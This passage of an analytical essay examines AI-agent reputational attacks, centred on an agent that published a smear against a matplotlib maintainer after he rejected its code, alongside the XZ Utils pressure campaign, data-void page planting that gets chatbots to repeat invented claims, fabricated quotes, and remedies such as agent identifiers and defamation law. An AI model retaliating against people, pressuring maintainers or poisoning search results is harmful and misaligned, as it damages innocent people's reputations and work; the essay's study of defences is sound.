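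In April 2022 an account named Jigar Kumar began complaining that one of Tan's changes was taking too long, although Collin had already accepted four others. In May an account named Dennis Ens asked whether the Java version of the software still had a maintainer. Collin apologised for being slow and said Tan might have a bigger role in future.

The messages became harsher in June. Kumar wrote that Collin, the maintainer, had lost interest. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded them that he was unpaid. Ens said he was sorry about Collin's mental health but that "the community desires more", and asked why Collin did not hand over part of the project. By the end of the month Collin was calling Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

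By December 2022, Tan could change the official code directly, and in February 2024 Tan hid a backdoor in it. The backdoor would have let the attacker run any command on vulnerable Linux systems without logging in. New accounts then pressed Debian, a widely used version of Linux, to adopt the latest release. When a Debian contributor objected to their methods, one account dismissed the objection as "a policy debate" that was delaying an urgent fix. Debian adopted the release on 27 March. The next day, the programmer Andres Freund privately warned Debian about the backdoor, and Debian went back to an older version.

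It is not certain that the complaints were part of the plot. Cox thinks Kumar and Ens were probably fakes, partly because their email addresses appeared nowhere else online, even in leaked data. Securelist's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident* considers three possibilities: a small team ran the whole campaign, one person ran all the accounts, or Tan was a genuine contributor whom attackers manipulated in early 2024. In the third case, the complaints could have been a coincidence. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* notes that criticism of slow maintainers is common in free software, so Collin would have found a fake campaign hard to recognise.

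Cox believes the pressure worked. But Collin had mentioned a bigger role for Tan before the harshest messages arrived, citing his own limited resources. The campaign may have sped up a decision he was already considering.

In the model, the accounts imposed a small but almost certain loss. If Collin would have paid $600 to be free of the complaints, that alone would have outweighed a $500 cost of giving in. A 2 per cent chance of losing $20,000 would not, because the expected loss is only $400. The promise of relief was also believable, because Tan was already doing some of the work. Constant complaints combined with an offer of help may work better than blackmail on a tired volunteer.

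### What an agent could do more cheaply

An agent could now do much of this work for very little money. It could write useful code, run several accounts, and search years of public messages for maintainers who sound exhausted. Securelist noticed that the three accounts made similar spelling and grammar mistakes, which a language model could easily avoid.

An AI agent would find it harder to supply the patience that the XZ Utils attack required. Tan contributed more than 500 changes to various projects, and almost 28 months passed between the first change to XZ Utils and the backdoor. Faster writing would not have made Collin trust a stranger much sooner. An agent would also have to follow one plan through hundreds of sessions without giving itself away, whereas MJ Rathbun published its attack the day after Shambaugh closed its request.

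But someone with many agents could pressure the maintainers of a hundred projects at once, and would not need all of them to give way. The XZ Utils case is therefore a better guide to what people might do with agents than to what misaligned agents will do by themselves.

### Sharing the decision

Collin was the sole maintainer of XZ Utils, while Shambaugh was enforcing a rule shared by the whole matplotlib project. An attacker gains less by threatening one person when a group shares the rule. If Shambaugh had given in and merged the code, the other maintainers could presumably have removed it.

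How much sharing a decision protects against coercion depends on how many people must approve it. Suppose an attacker threatens three maintainers separately, and each has a 10 per cent chance of giving in. If any one of them can approve a change alone, the chance that at least one gives in is about 27 per cent, so the project is easier to coerce than it would be with a single maintainer. If two must approve it, the chance that at least two give in is about 3 per cent. A public campaign that frightened all three together would weaken this protection.

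Matplotlib's experience is encouraging but limited evidence. A month after the attack, Shambaugh said that he was more excited about volunteering than before and that the core developers were still meeting and talking (Weiss, 2026, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*). He also said that he had never been afraid and that anyone in such a public role needs a thick skin. The project kept its rule after an attack on one maintainer, but we can't tell from this case whether colleagues would have kept a frightened maintainer from giving in.

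Organisations seem to learn to refuse extortion demands. Veeam, which owns Coveware, reports that the share of ransomware victims who paid fell from 77 per cent to 20 per cent over six years. Better backups were part of the reason, but backups can't protect a person's reputation. Coveware also says that a company needs to see extortion only once to learn how little it gains by dealing with the criminals. A maintainer facing an agent's threat for the first time has no such experience, unless colleagues can share theirs.

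Colleagues can help only if they know about the threat. NSCR, a Dutch crime research institute, quotes a sextortion victim who could always count on her family and friends but was too ashamed to tell them. A project could partly avoid this problem by letting any reviewer pass a decision to someone else without giving a reason. That would protect the decision even if the blackmailed reviewer told no one, but it requires a second reviewer, which Collin's project did not have.

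## Accusations read and repeated by software

Shambaugh could answer the agent's article because he had seen it. A job applicant can't respond if a recruiter asks a chatbot about them, reads a two-line summary of an accusation and moves on to the next candidate. An accusation can do this harm even if few people read it and the victim isn't frightened. Shambaugh was worried about this when he wondered what ChatGPT would tell a future employer.

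For an accusation to affect a hiring decision through a chatbot, a search engine must index it, the chatbot's search must retrieve it, the model must include it in its answer, and the recruiter must act on the answer without opening the source. Any of these steps can fail. The model can also qualify the accusation with a warning, or make it sound stronger by omitting that it comes from a new blog run by an anonymous agent.

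### Following a planted page

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) measured most of this path in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*. They invented 56 harmless claims, such as one about why small aircraft at an air show are always red, and published one web page about each. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in neutral, excited and sceptical tones, which produced 504 answers.

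The planted page turned up in 31 per cent of the answers, and nearly all of those repeated its content and linked to it. The choice of website had the largest effect. Pages on new sites that nobody had submitted to Google never appeared. Pages on an old domain, or on new sites that the researchers had submitted to Google by hand, appeared in 42 per cent of answers. Gemini used the old domain much more often than the new sites, while ChatGPT used the new sites slightly more often.

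MJ Rathbun's blog was new, so chatbots might never have found it on their own. But the agent linked to the article from matplotlib's public thread, news coverage followed, and within a day the article was on the first page of Google results for Shambaugh's name. An agent whose target got no news coverage wouldn't have that help, though it could submit the page to Google itself.

Better writing would probably not help a page get through this stage. Guerra and colleagues gave most of their pages features supposed to attract chatbots, such as statistics, citations and an early summary, and found no significant benefit. In a separate analysis of its searches, ChatGPT was less likely to retrieve or cite pages with fluent prose.

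Only 27 per cent of the answers that used planted content carried a warning about it. Sceptical questions drew more warnings, but a recruiter who hasn't heard an accusation has no reason to ask one. Of 50 answers to neutral questions, 8 had a warning. Taking retrieval and warnings together, about three in ten answers about the more visible pages repeated an invented claim without a warning.

That figure may be too high for accusations against people. The questions contained unusual terms or claims from the planted page, because the researchers assumed somebody had already persuaded the user to ask about them. A search for an applicant's name would also bring up whatever else is online about that person. On the other hand, only one page supported each claim, and a group of agents could publish several pages that seemed to confirm each other.

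### Why a private name is often a data void

The researchers Golebiewski and boyd first described data voids in search engines. These are subjects with so little reliable coverage that anyone who publishes on them can supply most of the search results.

A search for a private person's name might find only a staff profile, an old race result and a locked social media account. Even someone with a long public record can have a data void on a particular question. Shambaugh's years of contributions to matplotlib are easy to find, but hardly anyone had written about whether he treated contributors fairly until the agent did. A common name gives some protection, because an accusation may get lost among pages about other people, but software could also attach it to the wrong person.

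Someone who attacks a job applicant doesn't have to get people to search for the name, as they would with a newly invented term, because employers look up applicants anyway.

People who guard their privacy can leave less information online to counter an accusation. Shambaugh had removed his details from data brokers, and he says his blog blocks AI scrapers and he couldn't work out how to turn the block off. A chatbot might therefore have been able to read the agent's article but not his reply. News coverage supplied the missing information in his case, but most targets will not get any coverage.

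### Tests with claims about people

The BBC reporter Thomas Germain tried this on himself in 2026. He describes in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* how he published an article on his little-read website ranking technology journalists by how well they ate hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a South Dakota contest that never took place. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google were repeating his claims as fact.

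Germain also invented several traffic police officers famous for hula-hooping. When his interviewer searched for them during the conversation, Google's AI summary described a sergeant in Portland and an officer in Miami, neither of whom exists. By then Germain had contacted the companies, which told him they knew about the problem and were working on it.

Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to take the title from Germain with an article about a later contest in Paris, and failed. Germain thinks his version won because other pages had repeated it, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false. If he is right, a news story that debunks a smear could also make the smear easier for software to find. The target's reply might then have to compete with several pages that repeat the accusation, though a model that reads those pages properly will find the correction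 in them.

These claims were silly, and nobody had a reason to dispute them. Chatbots may be more careful with an accusation of misconduct. In Guerra and colleagues' experiment, planted pages had the least effect when the question assumed a conspiracy, perhaps because such questions set off safeguards, though the researchers could not confirm this. But a recruiter's request to summarise what is known about an applicant contains nothing that would set off a safeguard.

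The recruiter might still open the link and see what kind of site it is. Germain says people now do this much less, and that the traffic Google sends to other websites has fallen by as much as 70 per cent for some kinds of searches since its AI summaries appeared.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known measurements concern Russian propaganda. Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites, published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Sadeghi and Blachez work for NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), they reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 per cent of the time. They argue that the network publishes for chatbots rather than for human readers.

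The Decoder noted that one Pravda site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. A page with hardly any human readers could still influence people through a widely used chatbot, which may weaken the argument that scarce attention limits the harm from false stories.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller problem. They put 13 questions to four chatbots several times each, from Manchester and Bern. Of the 416 answers, 5 per cent supported a false claim and 8 per cent cited a Pravda site. Only four answers cited a Pravda site in support of a false claim, though some others presented the sites among conflicting reports. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones that get around safety filters, and for failing to separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as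 disinformation.

The obscure questions matter most for a private person. Nearly all the citations of Pravda sites came in answers about details mainstream outlets had not covered, which is why Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids rather than a successful Russian campaign. The low rate they found is still somewhat reassuring, because ten of their 13 questions were of this kind. But a chatbot can check even an obscure claim about the war in Ukraine against a huge amount of related reporting. There was no such reporting for most of Guerra and colleagues' invented topics, and there would be very little for an unknown person accused of bullying.

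Mezha reports that in a broader NewsGuard test in 2025, chatbots repeated false claims 35 per cent of the time, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. Sadeghi attributes the increase to live web search, which chatbots now use to answer questions they once declined. An employer would find such a chatbot more useful, but the person accused would be better off if it declined to answer.

### The quotations Ars Technica invented

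Software can also add its own false material. On 13 February 2026, three days after Shambaugh closed the agent's request, Ars Technica covered the attack in an article by Benj Edwards, its senior AI reporter, and Kyle Orland. The article attributed to Shambaugh's blog several sentences he never wrote. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reprints one of them, which predicts that communities built on volunteer effort will need new "tools and norms".

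According to Harrison Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, Edwards said he was working from bed with a fever when he tried to use an experimental AI tool to extract exact quotations from the blog. When the tool failed, he said, he asked ChatGPT why and ended up with a paraphrase that he mistook for Shambaugh's own words. Shambaugh had similarly guessed that a chatbot made up plausible quotations because his blog blocked it.

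Shambaugh and the magazine's readers soon noticed. Ars Technica took the article down, either later the same Friday, according to 404 Media, or two days later, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*. On Sunday the editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, called the quotations "a serious failure of our standards" in Ars Technica's *Editor’s Note* (2026) and apologised to readers and to Shambaugh. Edwards took full responsibility and said Orland had played no part in the error. By the end of the month the magazine had completed a review, promised readers a guide to how it uses AI, and dismissed Edwards.

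Someone who holds the escalation view can point out how many protections failed. The magazine had a written policy against publishing unlabeled AI-generated material, and the reporter covered AI for a living. The false quotations also appeared under a name that readers trusted, which gave them credibility that an anonymous agent lacks.

A supporter of the limits view can reply that the false quotations were online for two days at most and that the person responsible lost his job over them. Shambaugh agrees that the magazine's response showed society's systems of trust working, but he argues that autonomous agents break those systems. He had earlier written that the invented quotations were the best example he could give of what is at stake.

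Aftermath's *Story About AI Being Mean Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* criticizes the magazine for deleting the story, since publications normally correct inaccurate stories instead. Shambaugh asked the magazine to restore the text and state exactly what was wrong, because some people had taken the withdrawal to mean that the attack itself was in doubt.

Accountability worked here because the article was public. Anyone could compare the quotations with the blog, and the misquoted man was following the coverage. A chatbot's answer to a recruiter is private, so somebody could lose a job over an invented detail that only the recruiter saw. The episode is weaker evidence that software will spread smears, because the invented quotations were bland and did not repeat the agent's accusations.

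### What a screening tool would do with an accusation

The agent's article becomes a risk when screening software searches the web for a candidate's name, or when a recruiter does the same with an ordinary chatbot. A program that ranks CVs against a job description reads only what applicants send in, so it would never come across the article.

How much harm this causes depends on how many employers use such tools and which sources the tools accept. A tool that checks only professional profiles and court records would miss a hostile blog. The harm also depends on how much one bad page lowers a candidate's rating. Neither Guerra and colleagues nor Germain tested this; they checked only whether a false claim appeared in an answer. A direct test would give a model the same application with and without an accusation in its search results, and compare the ratings.

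Suppose one employer in ten asks a chatbot about applicants, and three answers in ten repeat the accusation without a warning, the rate Guerra and colleagues found for visible pages. Someone who applied for 30 jobs would lose a fair hearing about once, and might never notice. If every employer asked a chatbot, it would happen about nine times. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and three in ten is probably too high for a person with some other presence online, but the harm depends heavily on how many employers ask chatbots.

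If many employers use the same few chatbots, their mistakes could also become more alike. Thirty recruiters who read the agent's article themselves would probably disagree about it, and some would find it ridiculous, but if they all asked the same chatbot instead, they may all get much the same summary. Chatbots' answers do vary a little. In Alyukov and colleagues' test, Gemini's answers to the same question differed in 17 per cent of comparisons.

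### Comparing sources and correcting errors

A recruiter who asks a chatbot may still be less likely to be misled than a busy one who uses a search engine. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about false Russian, Chinese and Iranian stories in July 2026. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and they left false stories unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. A recruiter who searched Google for Shambaugh's name the day after the attack would have found the agent's article without using AI, so a chatbot could have been an improvement.

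Chatbots can also assess where a claim comes from. When the researchers asked about a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT pointed out that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. A chatbot could tell a recruiter that the only source for an accusation is an AI agent whose code the applicant had rejected. MJ Rathbun was easy to recognise as such an agent because it complained openly that the project did not welcome AI agents. An agent that posed as a former colleague would be harder to recognise.

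The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the chatbots. They failed to challenge false stories more often than ordinary search links did, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk them most of the time. A recruiter may see one of these summaries without asking for it. Warnings can also come too late to help. Meta AI repeated one false story about Ukrainian soldiers and cast doubt on it only in the sixth paragraph.

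The stories in NPR's test had spread widely enough for NewsGuard to investigate them, but fact-checkers will rarely look into an accusation against a private person. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher whom NPR interviewed, has found that AI tools are less accurate on subjects where questionable sources are common and reliable ones are scarce.

The companies can correct their products centrally, which makes these errors easier to fix than a rumour that has already spread from person to person. After NPR shared its results, Bing stopped producing summaries for the questions it had failed, and Google said some of its answers had changed. But somebody has to report the error. Victims could regularly check what the main chatbots say about them and complain or sue for defamation, but they would have to guess what a recruiter had asked. Improvements also may not last. NewsGuard found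 in 2026 that Claude was handling Russian claims worse than in May 2025, when it had given false information in response to only 3 of 45 prompts.

A simpler option is for the recruiter to ask the chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that this usually produces a better answer. It takes a few seconds, but a recruiter with 200 applications may not bother for a candidate they have just decided to reject.

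## Checking claims and tracing the agent's owner

Asking a chatbot to recheck its sources takes seconds, but finding out whether an accusation is true can take much longer. According to Brandolini's law, refuting a false claim takes about ten times as much effort as making one. Shambaugh cited the law to explain why people believed the agent's article, but the figure comes from a programmer's maxim and was not measured.

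### What a reply costs

The matplotlib case fits the law. The operator had sent the agent only a few short messages, while Shambaugh spent hours writing his reply. To use invented figures, if the agent's article cost $1 in model fees and the reply took four hours worth $50 each, refuting the attack would cost 200 times as much as making it.

Many targets would need longer than he did, because he was unusually well prepared. The dispute had also taken place in a public thread, so he could link to the evidence instead of gathering it. He predicts that the next thousand targets won't be ready.

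However, targets don't have to refute claims that nobody reads. Renée DiResta, who used to study influence operations at Stanford, writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that six covert networks aimed at the 2022 US midterms produced 705,864 tweets. Of these, 592,333 (84 per cent) got no likes. If targets had to answer only 16 per cent of attacks, their average cost per attack in the invented example would fall from $200 to $32.

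Waiting to see whether an attack spreads before replying makes sense for social media posts, where the danger is a public row. It works less well for a web page about a private person, because the target can't see whether anyone important, such as a recruiter, has read it. When the danger is that someone will search for the target's name, it is probably better to publish a short reply early, even though this may draw attention to the accusation. Some readers may also keep a lower opinion of the target after accepting the correction.

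### Fact-checkers and crowd-written notes

Other people could do some of the checking. Users of X can propose a note correcting a post, and X displays the note only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) estimated that a note cut later reposts by about 46 per cent. The reduction over a post's whole life was only about 12 per cent, because much of the sharing happened before the note appeared.

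Coverage is a bigger problem than speed. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (2025) found that more than 90 per cent of the notes that users proposed on X never appeared publicly. An accusation against a volunteer programmer would probably attract few raters. A note could appear on a post that linked to MJ Rathbun's blog, but not on the blog itself. Since July 2025, X has also let AI programs propose notes, which should make drafting faster, but people still have to rate them.

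AI fact-checking is fast and can cover far more claims, but its accuracy depends on what people have already published. If someone is accused of bullying a colleague in a private meeting, a chatbot has nothing to look up and can't tell whether the accusation is true.

An unsure answer can also do harm. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which people saw political headlines with ChatGPT's verdicts. When ChatGPT was unsure about a false headline, people became more likely to believe it. The experiment used an early model, but a more capable one would still have to be unsure about events that nobody recorded.

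### Detecting AI text and signing images

Judging whether a person or a machine wrote a text is a different task. People can be good at it. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), five experienced users judged 300 articles, and their majority verdict was wrong about only one. Software has sometimes done much worse. Liang and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on English essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors wrongly flagged 61 per cent of the essays as machine-written.

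Even a perfect detector of AI writing would have added little in Shambaugh's case, because MJ Rathbun said it was an AI agent. Detection could help more against an agent that posed as a former colleague. But many honest people use AI to write, including some who are reporting real misconduct in a second language. If readers learned to dismiss any accusation that showed signs of AI writing, they would dismiss some true ones.

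For images, the main alternative to detection is a signed record of origin. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. A camera or editing program attaches a cryptographically signed record of how it made or changed the file. Anyone can then check which device or program signed the record and whether the file has changed since.

These records are often lost. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with such a record to eight platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any notice that it was not real. Someone making a fake can also use software that adds no record. A missing record proves very little, because most genuine photographs also lack one.

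A valid record shows where a picture came from, but not whether the caption is true. A real photograph of two people at dinner doesn't prove they are having an affair, and someone falsely accused of an affair can't disprove it with a signed picture. Many reputational attacks, including the one on Shambaugh, consist only of text, and their truth depends on what a person did or why. Signed records would be most useful to news organisations and to people who need to show that their own evidence is genuine.

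### Why the operator stayed anonymous

Someone who can't disprove an accusation may still be able to find out who is responsible for it. The operator of MJ Rathbun ran the agent on a sandboxed virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the rest of the system, and gave it its own accounts. This is a sensible way to stop an agent from leaking its owner's personal data, but it also kept the operator's name out of everything the agent did. Shambaugh found a few clues to the operator's location and background but kept them to himself because he did not want to start a witch hunt.

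His remark that such attacks have "zero traceability" is probably too strong. GitHub may have had login records, and the companies that supplied the models may have had payment details. A court could perhaps have ordered GitHub and those companies to disclose this information. But DiResta warns that technical records can suggest where accounts are run from without establishing who runs them.

When Shambaugh asked the operator to come forward, he suggested that they send him a unique code and then post the same code from one of the agent's accounts. This would prove that the sender controlled the account, but not who they were or whether they were telling the truth about the attack.

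### Identifiers for agents and people

An agent identifier would link an agent to its operator before anything went wrong. AI Frontiers, reporting on a workshop of 25 experts, describes systems that tie an agent's actions to registered records of its identity. In one possible design, the operator proves their identity to a registrar, which gives the agent a cryptographic key. The agent signs its posts and code with the key, and a site such as GitHub checks the signature. If the agent smears someone, the victim complains to the registrar, which can look up the operator.

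Chan and colleagues (2025) propose several related tools in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, including ways to bind an agent to a legally responsible person and to certify facts about how it behaves. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes delegation tokens, which show who authorised an agent to act. A token like this might have shown that MJ Rathbun's operator had authorised it to submit code and write a blog, but it would not have shown whether the operator wanted the attack.

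An operator can leave the identifier off and let the agent pose as a person. Companies that run commercial models could require identifiers, but nobody can impose that requirement on an open-weight model running on a private computer. AI Frontiers also raises the possibility of agents with no human operator, running on poorly monitored machines. Identifiers would therefore work best if sites refused unidentified agents, which would require them to tell agents from people.

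*Personhood credentials* (Adler et al., 2024) describes a digital credential meant to solve this second problem. With it, someone can prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing which person. An issuer, such as a government, gives each person only one. The cryptography prevents websites from linking a person's activity across services and the issuer from seeing where anyone uses the credential.

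A personhood credential would not have stopped MJ Rathbun if its operator had lent it one. But an operator with a hundred agents would have only one credential from each issuer, and a site that banned its holder could stop that person from using it to open another account. Personhood credentials would therefore do more against a swarm of agents than against a single badly supervised one. They would not help a victim find the operator, because they are designed to keep people anonymous.

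Tracing puts at risk people with good reasons to hide their names, such as whistleblowers, dissidents and victims of abuse. Hackers could also steal a register of operators, or a government could demand it. If sites required everyone's legal name, the people with the most to fear would be the most likely to stop speaking, while a determined attacker could use a stolen identity. It would be better for the registrar to keep operators' names secret unless a court orders their release. US courts often require some evidence of a valid claim before they unmask an anonymous speaker, and they could apply the same test to an agent's operator.

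### Who is responsible for what an agent publishes

If the victim can find the operator, defamation law may offer a remedy. According to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies*, someone suing in the United States must usually show a false and damaging statement of fact, publication to a third party, fault, and damages. The agent's claim that Shambaugh is insecure would probably fail the first requirement because it is an opinion, but an invented detail about what he did could count as a false statement of fact.

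An agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that responsibility falls on the people or companies agents act for, because agents themselves lack intentions. Their essay is summarised in the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The new liability surface of AI agents*. The operator could still be liable without having written the article. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that defamation has never required a defendant to have written the words. A defendant can be liable for publishing a defamatory statement, or continuing to publish it, with the required degree of fault.

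For a private person in the United States, that usually means showing at least negligence, which is a lack of reasonable care. Public figures must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. MJ Rathbun's operator had told the agent to blog and to answer people without asking first, and had not read the article before it was published. A court might consider that negligent. The case for negligence seems stronger after the agent reported the complaints, because the operator then knew something was wrong and still left the article online.

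Canadian law is more favorable to victims. The law firm Bennett Jones, in *When AI Speaks For Itself* (2026), discusses the matplotlib attack and notes that a Canadian claimant need not prove carelessness or intent. An individual might be liable for giving an agent objectives or rules that made it more likely to disparage people. The instruction not to stand down could count as such a rule. Bennett Jones also cites a 2024 case in which Air Canada was held liable for wrong information its website's chatbot gave, though that case was about misleading a customer, not defamation.

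The company that hosts the article is harder to sue under US law. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026) explains that under Section 230, a 1996 provision, a website usually does not legally count as the publisher of what its users post. Section 230 would probably protect GitHub, which hosted MJ Rathbun's blog. The protection may be weaker when a platform does more than host. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes a federal appeals court ruling that a platform's algorithmic recommendations were its own expression, and another judge's ruling that Section 230 covers decisions about publication but not about design.

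The law professor Eugene Volokh argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026) that Section 230 does not protect a company whose model wrote the words, because the company, unlike a host, helped to create the content. If it did, he points out, the victim of a chatbot's false accusation would have nobody to sue. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes the question as still contested.

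### Lawsuits over what AI wrote

Most of the relevant lawsuits are about chatbots and search summaries, not agents that publish on their own. In June 2026, Volokh counted the eighth and ninth such US claims in *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (The Volokh Conspiracy). Both came from a man who says Google's and X's AI tools reported that a court had found him responsible for fraud, when it had found only that he failed to register a securities offering.

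In the first well-known case, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a user that he had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. According to Mondaq's *When ChatGPT Lies*, the court decided that a reasonable reader would not take the output as fact, given OpenAI's warnings about errors. It also found no negligence, partly because an expert witness said OpenAI led the industry in trying to reduce such mistakes.

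This reasoning would help an operator less than it helped OpenAI. The agent's article appeared on a public blog as an account of real events, and the operator had made no comparable effort to prevent errors.

Later rulings have been more favourable to claimants. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, who says Google's AI falsely accused him of rape and other crimes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) reports that Starbuck relied partly on a statement by Google's AI that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that this figure was unreliable too. The judge decided only that the figure was possible, which is all Delaware requires at this stage, and left the effect of Google's disclaimers for later.

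Starbuck still has to prove his case. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) calls his theory for proving that Google knew or recklessly ignored the truth "sensational". A private person like Shambaugh would probably not have to prove knowledge or recklessness.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has better evidence of harm than most people could get. It says customers cancelled contracts after seeing a false claim in Google search results that the state attorney general had sued it, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that Google had tried too late to move Wolf River's lawsuit out of state court, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports. Wolf River learned of the error because customers explained why they had left, whereas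 rejected job applicants rarely get such an explanation.

The Regional Court of Munich went further in 2026, issuing a temporary injunction to stop Google's AI summaries from linking two publishers to scams. Google argued that users could check the sources, but the court treated the summaries as the company's own statements. Schneier on Security's *AI and Liability* (2026) relates the ruling to the distinction between a phone company, which isn't responsible for what callers say, and a newspaper, which is responsible for what it prints. Volokh expects that US law would often allow liability in such a case too, but that a temporary injunction would be harder to get. That difference matters to a victim who mainly wants the accusation removed before their next job application.

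### New rules on labels and liability

An operator who never asked for an attack might argue that the agent acted by itself. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) discusses whether developers, deployers or users should be able to make that argument. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they took reasonable care or could not have foreseen what happened.

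European rules fit the matplotlib case less well. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, makes producers liable for defective software without proof of carelessness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that this includes defects a system develops by learning after release. But the directive covers harms such as injury, damaged property and lost data, so a ruined reputation alone would not qualify. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

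The EU's AI Act also includes labelling rules, most of which were due to take effect in August 2026. People who publish AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. The rule does not cover purely personal use, so it might not apply to a hobbyist like MJ Rathbun's operator. A label wouldn't have changed much anyway, since the agent had already identified itself as an AI.

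Platform laws have a similar gap. Britain's Online Safety Act covers content that users generate or share on a service, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) asks whether this includes material that an agent decided to write and post while pursuing a general goal. Responsibility is clearer when a regulated platform spreads the material than when an agent publishes it alone.

Lawmakers still disagree about how much fault victims should have to prove. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a dispute over whether companies should pay for all harm their agents cause or only for harm that reasonable precautions would have prevented. Open models make it harder to decide who should pay, because one company may train the model, another may host it, and someone else may give it instructions.

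For an attack like the one on Shambaugh, finding the operator may matter more than settling that dispute. Suppose an agent's smear would cost its operator $20,000 in damages. If victims can trace only one operator in 20 but never have to prove carelessness, the expected cost is $1,000. If they can trace half of all operators but win only half of those cases, the expected cost is $5,000.

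## From harmed individuals to a weakened social order

A smear can do great harm to its victim and very little to anyone else. If a recruiter believes a false accusation and rejects a good programmer, the programmer may lose a year's salary, while the company hires the next candidate, who is probably almost as good.

Many such injustices would weaken institutions only if they drove away or frightened the people institutions rely on, or made accusations too unreliable to use. Even then, the damage would be limited if institutions could replace those people or judge people in other ways, such as through interviews and trial periods.

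### What reputation does

Game theorists explain the value of a good reputation with the theory of indirect reciprocity. People help those known to help others, so someone who helps a stranger today may later get help from a different stranger. Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2015) note in *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* that people behave this way in experiments, and that online commerce largely depends on it because buyers pay attention to sellers' reputations.

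In 1998 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund derived a condition for this kind of cooperation. Suppose a helper gives up c, the person helped gains b, and q is the chance of knowing another person's reputation. Cooperation can last only if q is greater than c/b. If the person helped gains five times what the helper gives up, people must know each other's reputations more than 20 per cent of the time. Otherwise, selfish people get so much help from those who don't know their record that they do better than people who help others.

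A smear makes a helpful person look selfish, which reduces the reward for being helpful. We can roughly add smears to the condition by multiplying q by the share of helpful people whose good reputation survives. If people know each other's reputations 90 per cent of the time, smears would have to ruin the reputations of about 78 per cent of helpful people before helping stopped being worthwhile. If they know them only 30 per cent of the time, ruining a third would be enough. On this simple account, cooperation can survive many smears, especially in groups whose members know each other well.

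Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, got a less reassuring result. Many earlier models assumed that everyone agrees about who is good. In these simulations, each person kept a private opinion of everyone else and sometimes misread what others did. The researchers tested eight rules for judging people that all sustain cooperation when everyone agrees. When people misread 5 per cent of the actions they saw, five of the eight rules could not sustain any cooperation in competition with people who always help and people who never do. Even when the most successful rule was common, people rarely cooperated more than 65 per cent of the time.

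Cooperation suffers because one mistaken judgment can lead to others. Suppose Ann wrongly thinks Ben is selfish and refuses to help him. People who know Ben is generous now think worse of Ann. Some refuse to help her, which makes them look bad to anyone who still likes her. A smear could have similar effects. If a software project drops a contributor because of a false accusation, people who know she is innocent will think the project cowardly, but if it keeps her, people who believe the accusation will think it tolerates misconduct.

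The model leaves out much of what people do about such disagreements. The simulated people cannot investigate a claim, sign a contract or go to court. They also cannot talk to each other, and according to Hilbe and colleagues, rules that fail when opinions are private may sustain full cooperation when people share and discuss what they know. Mistakes in the model are also random, whereas a smear has a chosen target.

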